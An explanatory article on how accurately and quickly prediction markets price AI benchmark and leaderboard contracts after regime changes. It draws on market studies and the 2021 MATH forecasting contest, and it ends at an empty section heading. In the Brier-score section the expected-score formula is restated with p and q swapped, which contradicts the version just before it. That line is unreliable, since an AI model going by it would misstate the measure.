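# How reliable are prediction markets on AI benchmarks and milestones after a regime change?

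## How prediction markets on AI work and how their reliability is measured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Because the payout is fixed, the price can be read as a rough probability. A contract that pays $1 and costs 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Many contracts on artificial intelligence depend on which company's model will rank first on the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where users vote between paired answers. Others depend on whether a system will reach a given benchmark score, or win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by a certain date. The magazine Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, with $25 million in volume on which labs will have the top models. AI is a small part of trading on these exchanges, which turn over billions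 of dollars a month, mostly on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

AI is a difficult subject for prediction markets because the methods, tests and available models all change, sometimes overnight, which can leave a price badly out of date within a day. How quickly and accurately prices adjust can be measured, but only after defining what a price measures and what would count as a wrong price.

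### From purchase to payout

A contract might pay $1 if a particular company leads the Arena leaderboard on 31 December. If one trader offers 60 cents for the Yes side and another offers 40 cents for the No side, the exchange matches them, and their payments fund the winner's $1. *Working with Event Contracts*, an introductory guide from the US exchange Kalshi, uses the same split. Kalshi takes the full stake in cash at the start, so nobody can lose more than they put in. Traders also don't have to wait for the result. Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lets holders close their position early or collect $1 per correct contract.

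A trader who buys 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents spends $60, and ends up with either $100 or nothing. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected payout is $70 and her expected profit $10, before costs. The costs are modest but real. On Polymarket, as of November 2026, the fee is

fee = number of contracts × rate × p × (1 − p)

where p is the price. Technology contracts carry a rate of 0.05, which makes $1.20 on this purchase. Only the trader who accepts an existing order pays it; the one whose order was waiting pays nothing.

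Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest any seller will accept. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best offer of 40, the site shows 37%, though nobody can trade immediately at 37 cents. When the gap exceeds ten cents, the site shows the last trade instead. After a surprise announcement, the people who quote prices may withdraw their orders while they work out what the news means. If this widens the gap past ten cents, the site may keep showing a trade from before the announcement.

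Polymarket and Kalshi decide outcomes differently. Polymarket tells traders that a market's written rules, not its title, determine the outcome. Anyone may propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. A second dispute sends the matter to a vote among holders of UMA, the crypto token behind the settlement system. Kalshi decides outcomes itself. If missing data or another contingency leaves an outcome undetermined, Kalshi splits the payout between the two sides in a way it considers fair, so a contract that normally pays $1 or nothing can occasionally pay an amount in between.

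### Why the price resembles a probability

Traders have an incentive to move the price toward their own beliefs. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 50% likely expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, but it is not obvious that this price matches the traders' average belief.

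Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived conditions under which it does. Suppose a trader has wealth y and belief q, the price is π, and she values money logarithmically, so that each further dollar matters less the richer she is. She then buys

x = y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Demand rises in a straight line with the gap between belief and price. If beliefs are unrelated to wealth, purchases and sales cancel exactly when π equals the mean of q. If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price becomes a wealth-weighted mean. That may be an improvement, if people got rich by being right.

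With other attitudes to risk, the price no longer equals the mean belief, but the gap is usually small. When beliefs are spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price is typically within one percentage point of the mean, with larger gaps near 0 and 1. The gap is largest when traders are risk-neutral and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, each buyer's dollar then buys twice as many contracts as each seller's, so the market balances only with twice as many sellers as buyers, and the price is at the 67th percentile of beliefs. These effects hardly matter for an AI contract priced at 50 cents, but they might account for a good part of the price of one at 3 cents.

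In theory, a prediction market's price at best equals the traders' mean belief, so if they all share an outdated picture of how AI progresses, the price will reflect their mistakes.

### Markets, platforms and surveys

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges. Manifold works the same way, but people trade mainly or wholly with a site currency. It hosts questions that the exchanges would never list, because, as Asterisk notes, it is the only one of the three that lets users write their own. It is therefore often the only place to look for a forecast on an obscure benchmark.

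Metaculus is a forecasting platform that combines probabilities stated by its users, without any trading. An old forecast can stay in the combined figure until the user revises it, so the figure may respond slowly to new information as much because users haven't returned to the site as because they doubt the information.

A one-off survey records opinion on a single date, so it has no price path, and it may not yield a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, polls found 62% of the public thought George W. Bush the likelier winner, while the contract on his re-election cost 55 cents. Both figures can be right, because a population in which most people think Bush slightly more likely to win will produce a large majority in the poll and a price not far above 50 cents.

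### What changes in a regime change

A regime change is a lasting shift in what drives AI results or how they are measured, so that past data mislead forecasters until they notice it. Regime changes take three forms.

- **How capability is produced.** Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, took DeepSeek R1 to the level of human experts in mathematics and coding, by the account of Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.
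- **How capability is measured.** The Arena leaderboard can rank the same models with or without style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of answer length and formatting, and the leader may differ.
- **Which models are available.** A company that traders had written off releases a model that goes straight to first place.

How prices should respond depends on the kind of change. A new training method should move prices on many benchmarks and dates, whereas a surprise release may matter only for contracts that expire before competitors respond. A new scoring rule can reverse a contract's outcome even if no model's capabilities have changed.

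### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. In symbols, a market is calibrated if

P(event happens | price = p) = p

for every p, so that contracts at 70 cents pay about 70% of the time. Checking this takes a lot of contracts. Among 20 independent contracts at 70 cents one expects 14 to pay, but the standard deviation is about 2, and anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. AI contracts are also far from independent. Ten contracts on ten companies' chances of leading the same leaderboard on the same day contain a single outcome.

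The Brier score measures accuracy contract by contract. With price p and outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is the average of (p − o)² over all contracts, and lower is better. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25, which Levy gives as the mark of an unskilled predictor. If the true chance is q, the score a price of p can expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected Brier score of a market price is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the true probability of the event and q is the probability implied by the price. The first term is randomness that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for a wrong price. If a new model raises the true chance of a milestone to 70% while the price stays at 40 cents, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The expected score at the correct price would be 0.21.

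The score of a single contract depends mostly on luck. Asterisk describes a Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of 2021. It was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. That gives the 3% forecast a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a true chance of 3% do happen, so one case isn't enough to tell whether the price was reasonable or too low.

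Measured reliability also depends on when the price is taken, since prices keep moving until settlement. Asterisk's own analysis used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each contract settled. That schedule works poorly for regime changes, because 30 days before settlement may fall before the surprise for one contract and after it for another. It makes more sense to count from the news and compare the prices just before it, a day later and a week later.

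### Time to the new price level

Repricing is when a market's price moves to a new level after news. Its speed is the time from the news until the price comes within a chosen distance of that level, the tolerance, and stays there. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result at 18:00, when the contract trades at 20 cents. The price reaches 60 cents by 18:10 and 75 by 20:00, then stays between 75 and 85 for the rest of the week. If the new level is taken as 80 cents, repricing took two hours with a tolerance of five cents, but ten minutes with a tolerance of 20 cents.

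So a claim about how fast a market adjusts depends on how the start and end of the adjustment are defined. The start time is often debatable, because rumours and leaked test results precede many releases. In a thin market, where so little money is on offer that a small trade moves the price, the first jump may reflect one person's opinion. And because the new level is defined by later prices, a market can score very well on speed even if it settles on the wrong price.

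### The drift test

A stricter standard asks whether anyone could have foreseen the next move. In an efficient market,

today's price = expected price tomorrow, given what is known today

If a contract costs 40 cents and everyone can see that its price will average 50 cents tomorrow, buying today earns ten cents on average. Traders who notice will close the gap, so today's price should equal the average price expected tomorrow. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. A price that shows predictable drift, meaning it moves in a foreseeable direction, is not a martingale.

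The rule is only approximate, because fees and the gap between bid and offer prices can make a two-cent drift unprofitable to correct. Prices can also drift because traders could earn interest elsewhere. Someone who can earn 3.5% a year should pay only about 96.6 cents for a contract certain to pay $1 in a year, and its price will rise gradually even if no one has made a mistake. Kalshi removes much of this distortion by paying interest on open positions, at a variable rate listed as 3.50%.

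Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that needs no knowledge of the news itself. They define the movement of a price path as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty at any moment as p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% and vanishes at 0 and 1. For a single step from p to p′, a little algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

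If the expected value of p′ is p, the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps,

expected sum of squared price changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

For a contract that runs to settlement, uncertainty ends at zero, so expected movement equals p(1 − p), where p is the starting price. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a bet that two coin tosses will both land heads. The chance starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

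Now take an invented AI contract that starts at 20 cents, climbs week by week and pays.

| Week | Price | Squared change | p(1 − p) | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | | 0.1600 | |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | −0.0675 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.2500 | −0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.0675 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 | 0.1600 |
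| Total | | 0.1300 | | 0.1600 |

A perfectly efficient market could produce the five-week climb in this chart, although it looks like a slow response to news that should have taken one week to absorb. Movement is 0.13 against an expected 0.16, and underreaction does produce too little movement on average. But suppose the contract says that no rival will overtake the current leader before the deadline. Every quiet week removes some of the danger, so the price should rise a little, and a rival's release would send it to zero. A perfectly efficient market would follow this exact climb one time in five and collapse before the deadline the other four times.

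A sudden jump doesn't show that a market is inefficient either. If the price goes from 20 cents to $1 in one step, movement is 0.64, four times the expected amount. When all the information arrives on one day, the price in an efficient market makes this jump 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time it drops to zero, with a movement of 0.04, so the average is the expected 0.16.

One price path cannot prove that a market is inefficient, because the equality concerns the average over all the paths that might have occurred. A single path can at most be improbable for an efficient market. Augenblick and Rabin show that a contract starting at 50 cents in such a market has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, and they can tighten that limit to about 2. For a contract starting at 20 cents, the simple version of the limit is 3.2, which would take 320 ten-cent swings to reach. Too little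 movement on one path never justifies rejecting efficiency, because of cases like the quiet climb. Selection weakens the evidence further, since anyone who studies a contract because its price leapt has already filtered for rare paths.

The remedy is to pool contracts. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the ordinary statistical test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. Contracts that start at 20 cents contribute 0.16 each, so this takes about 19 of them, preferably independent. Noise also distorts the measurement because it always adds movement. Random errors of two cents in each daily price add about 0.0008 a day, or 0.16 over 200 days, which is as much as the contract's whole expected movement. A thin market can therefore appear to overreact when its prices are only moving between bid and offer.

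The test can also miss a persistent tendency to underrate AI progress, because it detects prices that tend to fall back towards 50% or move away from it. If traders underrate progress, prices will drift up towards Yes across the whole range. The test counts this drift as too much movement below 50 cents and too little above it, and the two can cancel out. A simpler check is to record the prices of many contracts shortly after the news and see whether they keep moving in the same direction on average. There is some reason to expect that they would, because Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found underreaction to strong signals in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

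### Resolution risk

All of these yardsticks compare the price with the contract's payout, and the payout can part company with the event in the headline. Resolution risk is the chance that this happens. Writing "counted" for a decision that the contract pays,

P(contract pays) = P(event) × P(counted | event) + P(no event) × P(counted | no event)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a certain company will have the strongest AI model at the end of the year. If it does, there is an 85% chance that the leaderboard named in the contract's rules will rank it first, and if it does not, there is a 10% chance. A contract that pays $1 if the leaderboard ranks the company first will then pay with probability 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.625. The correct price is 62.5 cents, but a reader who takes this as the chance that the company will have the strongest model underestimates that chance by 7.5 percentage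 points.

Suppose the leaderboard now changes its scoring in a way that hurts this company's style of answer, and the 85% falls to 60%. The correct price drops to 45 cents, even though nobody has learned anything about the models.

Ordinary contract clauses produce such gaps. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, a January 2026 contract, used Arena scores with style control off. Accrue's *Will Company I have the #3 AI model*, a February contract on third place, used the default view, which has style control on. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, which would put Google ahead of xAI. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a correction to the leaderboard after the contract expires does not affect the outcome. Polymarket may also publish clarifications after trading begins, but they cannot alter the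 fundamental intent of the question.

Working backwards from a price to the event means estimating both conditional probabilities. With a for P(counted | event) and b for P(counted | no event),

P(event) = (price − b) / (a − b)

which returns 70% in the example, (0.625 − 0.10) / 0.75. The closer a and b are to each other, the less the price says about the event. If a leaderboard were so noisy that a was 0.55 and b was 0.45, an error of one cent in the price would shift the implied probability by ten points.

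## Evidence on accuracy and speed from prediction markets in general

Economists have compared the prices of hundreds of millions of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with the eventual outcomes. They found that prices on both exchanges are informative but have some consistent errors. Nearly all of this evidence concerns elections, sport, cryptocurrency, economic data and the weather. There is much less evidence on speed, and most of it comes from sport and the 2024 US presidential election.

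### Cheap contracts and expensive ones

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before each contract closed and, where trades existed, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Contracts with higher prices paid out more often. The average error shrank each day as closing approached and fell steeply on the last day.

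But cheap contracts paid less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones paid slightly more often. This is the favourite–longshot bias, which economists have known from betting markets for decades. Bürgi and colleagues estimated its size with a regression of each Yes contract's profit on its price. With both in cents, the fitted line is

average profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

At a price of 5 cents, the line implies an average loss of about 1.6 cents, so these contracts pay out about 3.4% of the time. The error is close to zero around 50 cents and becomes a gain of about 1.5 cents at 95 cents. The straight line is only a rough description (at 1 cent it implies a negative chance of winning), but it shows that an error of a cent or two can be a large share of a low price. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. The bias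 may be weakening, since the line's slope falls from 0.034 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025.

Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther analysed more than 124 million Polymarket trades and found prices "accurate most of the time", according to the trade publication Investment Officer. They also found that traders buy too much of Yes and of the default option. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found the same preference for Yes in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, in markets that mostly settle No.

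The size of the longshot bias depends on how you average returns. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. For settled contracts, they calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the contract until it settled, then averaged the results in three ways. An "event" here is a group of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election.

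| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshots do worse in events with many contracts, which lowers the first figure, and in events that attract the most longshot money, which lowers the second. The second figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. AI questions often involve many contracts. For example, "Which company will lead the leaderboard?" needs a contract for each company, and most will be cheap. This is a reason to expect longshots to be overpriced, though Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not find that returns fall steadily as the number of contracts rises.

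The bias matters much less to someone who only reads prices than to someone who trades on them. The 19% loss corresponds to an error of only 0.23 percentage points, because the average longshot token cost about 1.2 cents. When each contract counts equally, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Buyers still lost money on average because small errors on the cheapest contracts produce large percentage losses.

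### Differences by topic and time to settlement

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to ask whether a price of 70 cents means the same thing in different circumstances. For each combination of topic, time to settlement and trade size, Le fitted

logit(chance of paying) = a + b × logit(price)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). A calibrated market has a = 0 and b = 1. If a is near zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of the values of b for Kalshi:

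| Topic | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

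Averaged over topics and trade sizes, the slope b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. With b at 1.32 and a at zero, a 70-cent contract would pay out about 75% of the time and a 20-cent contract about 14%. Part of this may come from traders discounting a distant payout. The slope for politics is unusually high at almost every horizon. Le's estimate implies that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement pays out about 83% of the time.

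Applying such corrections to AI contracts would be a mistake. Roughly half of the variation among Le's slopes is estimation noise, and the ranking of topics changes between studies. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other categories, and their estimate for politics was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Differences in method could explain much of the change in ranking. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days and did not weight by trade size, whereas Le's table gives more weight to large trades. In political markets, that weighting alone raises b by 0.33 on average.

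Political contracts on Kalshi also have the best Brier score in Le's data, 0.119 against 0.156 to 0.185 for the other topics, despite having the worst calibration. Their prices are unusually good at separating events that happen from events that don't, but they are too close to 50%. So a market can reliably show which outcome is likelier even when its prices are poor estimates of the probability.

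The 2024 election led to a public dispute over the two kinds of accuracy. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Jack Such, Kalshi's head of media relations, objected in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the proper measure is calibration, and said Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure.

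Such has a point about hit rates, because perfectly calibrated favourites priced at 60 cents would still lose 40% of the time. Clinton and Huang also included every active political market on each exchange, so the sets of questions differed between exchanges. But calibration is an awkward defence for Kalshi's political markets, which Le found to be the worst calibrated on the exchange.

### Volume and thin markets

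The evidence that higher trading volume makes prediction markets more accurate is weaker than one would expect. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi contracts into fifths by volume. The fifth with the least trading had the strongest longshot bias, with a coefficient of 0.045, but the coefficients for the other fifths ranged from 0.032 to 0.039 and did not fall steadily as volume rose. Asterisk found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of its sample. In the potentially useful markets it tracked, volume levelled off in late 2024, but accuracy kept improving until early 2025.

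Large bets don't reliably bring better information either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le's b is 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the larger trades took place at less accurate prices. On Polymarket, the difference did not hold up under stricter tests. In sport, it was close to zero.

One possible reason is that high volume can come from a few people. DL News describes a French trader who held $42 million of bets on a Republican victory in 2024 and, at one point, more than 20% of all the Yes shares on Donald Trump. Trump won, so this is not a good example of money making a price less accurate, but the price partly reflected one man's opinion and not just the combined judgement of a large crowd.

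The markets most like those on obscure AI benchmarks are largely missing from these comparisons. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of volume or a final bid-offer gap of more than 20 cents, and Le excluded those with fewer than ten trades. Even after filtering, a typical contract in the Kalshi study had less than $10,000 of volume. Asterisk considered the $8,000 average of Kalshi's old COVID markets too low to be credible, and around half of the contracts in the study would fail that standard.

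Asterisk also argues that a story must already be quite large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price, so the exchanges can monitor known risks but not detect new ones. If that is right, a market on a little-known benchmark will have few traders until a surprising result makes the news, and its price before then will poorly reflect what informed people expected.

### How quickly prices absorb news

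Croxson and Reade's 2014 study of the British betting exchange Betfair found that prices adjusted almost instantly to public news during sports events, as cited in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026). Sport is close to the easiest case, because everybody learns of a goal at once and thousands of earlier matches show how much a goal changes each team's chance of winning. A new AI model's test results may come out over days, and there may be no comparable case to show how far a price should move.

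Elections are a closer comparison, because traders can agree on what happened and still disagree about its importance. Aktuğ and Torul compared nine platforms during the 2024 presidential campaign, using prices taken every five minutes. They estimated where changes in the common underlying price first appeared. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of the changes, and no bookmaker accounted for more than 11%. Polymarket led in the five-minute data, but Betfair led in hourly data.

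Those minute-by-minute rankings should be read with some caution. Aktuğ and Torul attribute the difference to Polymarket's use of an automated pricing formula, though they acknowledge that this description simplifies its design. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, instead describe Polymarket as matching traders' orders in a central order book. The price data also look coarse. Polymarket's price changed in only 1.1% of the five-minute intervals, or about once every seven and a half hours, although Tsang and Yang counted 3.65 million trades in its three main presidential contracts over ten months.

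Prices for the same contract differed by 6.2 percentage points on average between platforms. Some of this gap may be bookmakers' profit margins, which Aktuğ and Torul did not remove from the odds. Legal barriers also stopped traders from closing the gap, since US residents could not use Betfair and money could not move freely between platforms. The speed at which prices adjust may therefore depend on the platform.

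Tsang and Yang tracked the price of a contract on a Trump victory from two hours before to four hours after each of three surprises. The debate between Joe Biden and Trump raised the price by about 11 cents at the peak, but by the end of the four hours it was only 2 cents above where it had started. The assassination attempt on Trump also raised it by about 11 cents, and that increase lasted. When Biden withdrew from the race, the price fell by about 4 cents at most and ended roughly 2 cents down, despite very heavy trading.

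The two 11-cent jumps show that the size of a first move is a poor guide to whether it will last. The contract that jumped after the debate had fallen about 9 cents from its peak by the end of the four hours. The debate also sharply lowered the price of a Biden victory, so the same news can change one contract's price permanently and another's only briefly.

Even with exact timestamps, it is hard to attribute a price change to a single event. Elon Musk endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the assassination attempt, so the lasting increase in Trump's price may partly reflect that endorsement. Similarly, Biden endorsed Kamala Harris 27 minutes after announcing his withdrawal. The price of a Harris victory had already been rising for some time before the announcement, which means that traders had partly anticipated it. A small price movement may therefore be the correct response, even to enormous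 news.

Over longer periods, Clinton and Huang found signs of inefficiency. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and their daily changes were only weakly related. Opportunities for arbitrage, or buying on one exchange and selling on another for a profit, peaked in the last two weeks, when information was most plentiful. DL News reports that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets showed negative serial correlation, meaning that a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. Clinton thinks traders were often reacting to one another instead of to political news.

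The reversals are the weakest part of that case. If the 58% includes every market with a negative correlation, however small, about half of all markets would qualify by chance, and ordinary movement between bid and offer prices would add more. The disagreement between exchanges is stronger evidence, because when two prices for an identical contract differ, at least one must be wrong.

### Underreaction and overreaction

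How far a forecaster should move after news depends on how common regime changes are and how clear the news is. Let h be the probability, before the news, that a change has taken place. Let L be the number of times likelier the news is if it has. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a change after the news = L × h / (1 − h)

If changes are common and the signal is clear (h = 30%, L = 9), the probability of a change should rise to 79%. If changes are rare and the signal is weak (h = 2%, L = 1.5), it should rise only to 3%. A person who adds 20 points in both situations will reach 50% in the first, which is far too low, and 22% in the second, which is far too high.

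*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) found in laboratory experiments that people underreacted in unstable settings with clear signals and overreacted in stable settings with noisy ones. Augenblick and colleagues also found underreaction to strong signals. AI is an unstable subject, so these findings suggest that people will underreact to a large, well-documented jump in a benchmark score. They might overreact to a shift of a few points on a leaderboard, which is a noisier signal.

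Prices can be accurate even when many traders are wrong, if a better-informed minority has enough money to correct them. There is some evidence that such a minority exists. According to the Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram and co-authors found that 44% of the Polymarket accounts they had classified as skilled remained skilled in a separate sample, compared with about 10% for actively managed mutual funds. Prices move closer to the eventual result when skilled traders account for more of the trading.

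Being rich on Polymarket is poor evidence of belonging to this group. Only 12% of the biggest winners outperformed a benchmark based on 10,000 random simulations of their trades. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a different set of events. These results suggest that much of the extra influence richer traders have on prices is due to luck.

The longshot bias shows that a psychological error can survive in prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on cheap contracts, including those who posted their own offers and waited for someone to accept. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the bias both among traders who accepted existing offers and among those who posted them. The first group lost 31.5% on an average contract, and the second lost 9.6%. In their model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate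 small probabilities are enough to reproduce the pattern.

The evidence for over- and underreaction is less complete. The price that rose and fell after the debate looks like overreaction to an ambiguous signal, but nobody knows what the right price was an hour later. The political prices Le studied were too close to 50%, which would happen if traders responded too little to accumulated evidence, but it can also happen for other reasons.

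Market prices can also move because traders are protecting themselves from losses, a source of error that doesn't arise when one person states a probability. Tsang and Yang found that, among existing traders, the most active responded most in the half hour after a shock, and that traders' holdings strongly predicted who traded and who switched sides. Some of them were probably trying to limit a loss, and their orders moved the price whether or not they had a considered view of the news. The same could happen after an AI release if a few people hold large positions on the company that has just lost its lead.

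### What exists on AI questions

These studies don't report AI contracts separately because they make up too little of trading. Neither Bürgi and colleagues nor Le has a technology category for Kalshi, and Le puts technology launches on Polymarket under "Other". The closest category is Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Tech, which contains 4,308 contracts and $260 million of purchases over more than three years, about 1% of the money in their sample.

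Tech contracts show the usual pattern. When each contract counts equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% (95% interval about 6% to 36%) and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. The figures are almost the same when each dollar counts equally, but the longshot loss is then not statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI contracts were a tenth of the category and otherwise similar, the contract-weighted interval for their longshots would be about three times as wide, from a loss of 68% to a gain of 27%, so a study of AI longshots alone could easily fail to detect a loss.

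AI contracts may also differ from other contracts in who has inside knowledge. Bartlett found that trades move prices more in single-name markets (in finance, those tied to one company) than in broad-based ones, in a way that indicates better-informed traders. Contracts on which laboratory will have the top model are similar, since a laboratory's employees know what it is about to release. Informed trading could move prices before an announcement, which would improve the forecast but make the response to the announcement look smaller.

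An Asterisk article argues that existing AI markets are too poor to help anyone make a decision. Its main examples are Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, which cover too short a period and rely on Arena's user votes. This criticism is about the questions, so the prices could still be accurate answers to them. The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and argues that such forecasts could make prediction markets obsolete.

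The same author was previously chief technology officer of Metaculus and credits it with thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years. That record covers far more than AI, so forecasts could be well calibrated overall and still be persistently wrong about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check calibration for artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Their RAND report was drafted mainly by language models under human direction.

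A larger sample of AI contracts would help only if researchers also recorded when regime changes happened. Suppose 2% of the prices in a sample come from the days after a regime change and are 30 percentage points too low. If the other prices have no error, the average error is only 0.6 points. The market would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though its prices were badly wrong after each regime change.

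## The MATH benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022

One of the best-documented cases of forecasters missing a regime change in AI comes from a prize contest, not a market. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, invited forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the record was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the first deadline, but the best score by then was 50.3%.

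### A contest with prizes

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. Entrants submitted probability distributions over possible scores rather than trading with one another. They competed for a fixed prize fund of $30,000, which covered the four benchmarks and two questions about computing power. Only $3,000 was for 2022. If the six questions shared that money equally, the first MATH forecast offered an average of less than $10 to each of the 60 to 70 participants.

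Someone convinced that models would soon do well on MATH could have kept buying cheap contracts on an exchange until the price moved, but in the contest that person was only one entrant among dozens. The fixed prize fund also gave entrants a reason not to share their arguments, since helping a rival could cost them money. Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasts looked more confident than the forecasters were.

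MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and a model must produce each answer rather than pick one from a list. In issue 240 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2021) described it as an area "where just scaling things up doesn't help". The other benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level), a video-recognition test, and a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

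| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they considered 90% likely to contain the score. If such an interval leaves 5% on each side, the forecasters gave MATH less than a 5% chance of reaching 50.3%, and probably much less, because the result was far above the interval. The number of misses alone is weaker evidence, because four calibrated and independent forecasts would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time.

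Better pay and a better entry form might not have helped much. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the shape of their distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, but Google reached 50.3% in 2022. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, thought the result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even if the form had accepted any distribution. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the contest's forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%.

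The size of the first-year error was partly due to luck, though. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been almost six points too high, and the forecasters might have seemed too optimistic about progress on MATH. The forecasts for later years are a fairer test. The contestants expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years earlier than they expected.

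### How the score jumped

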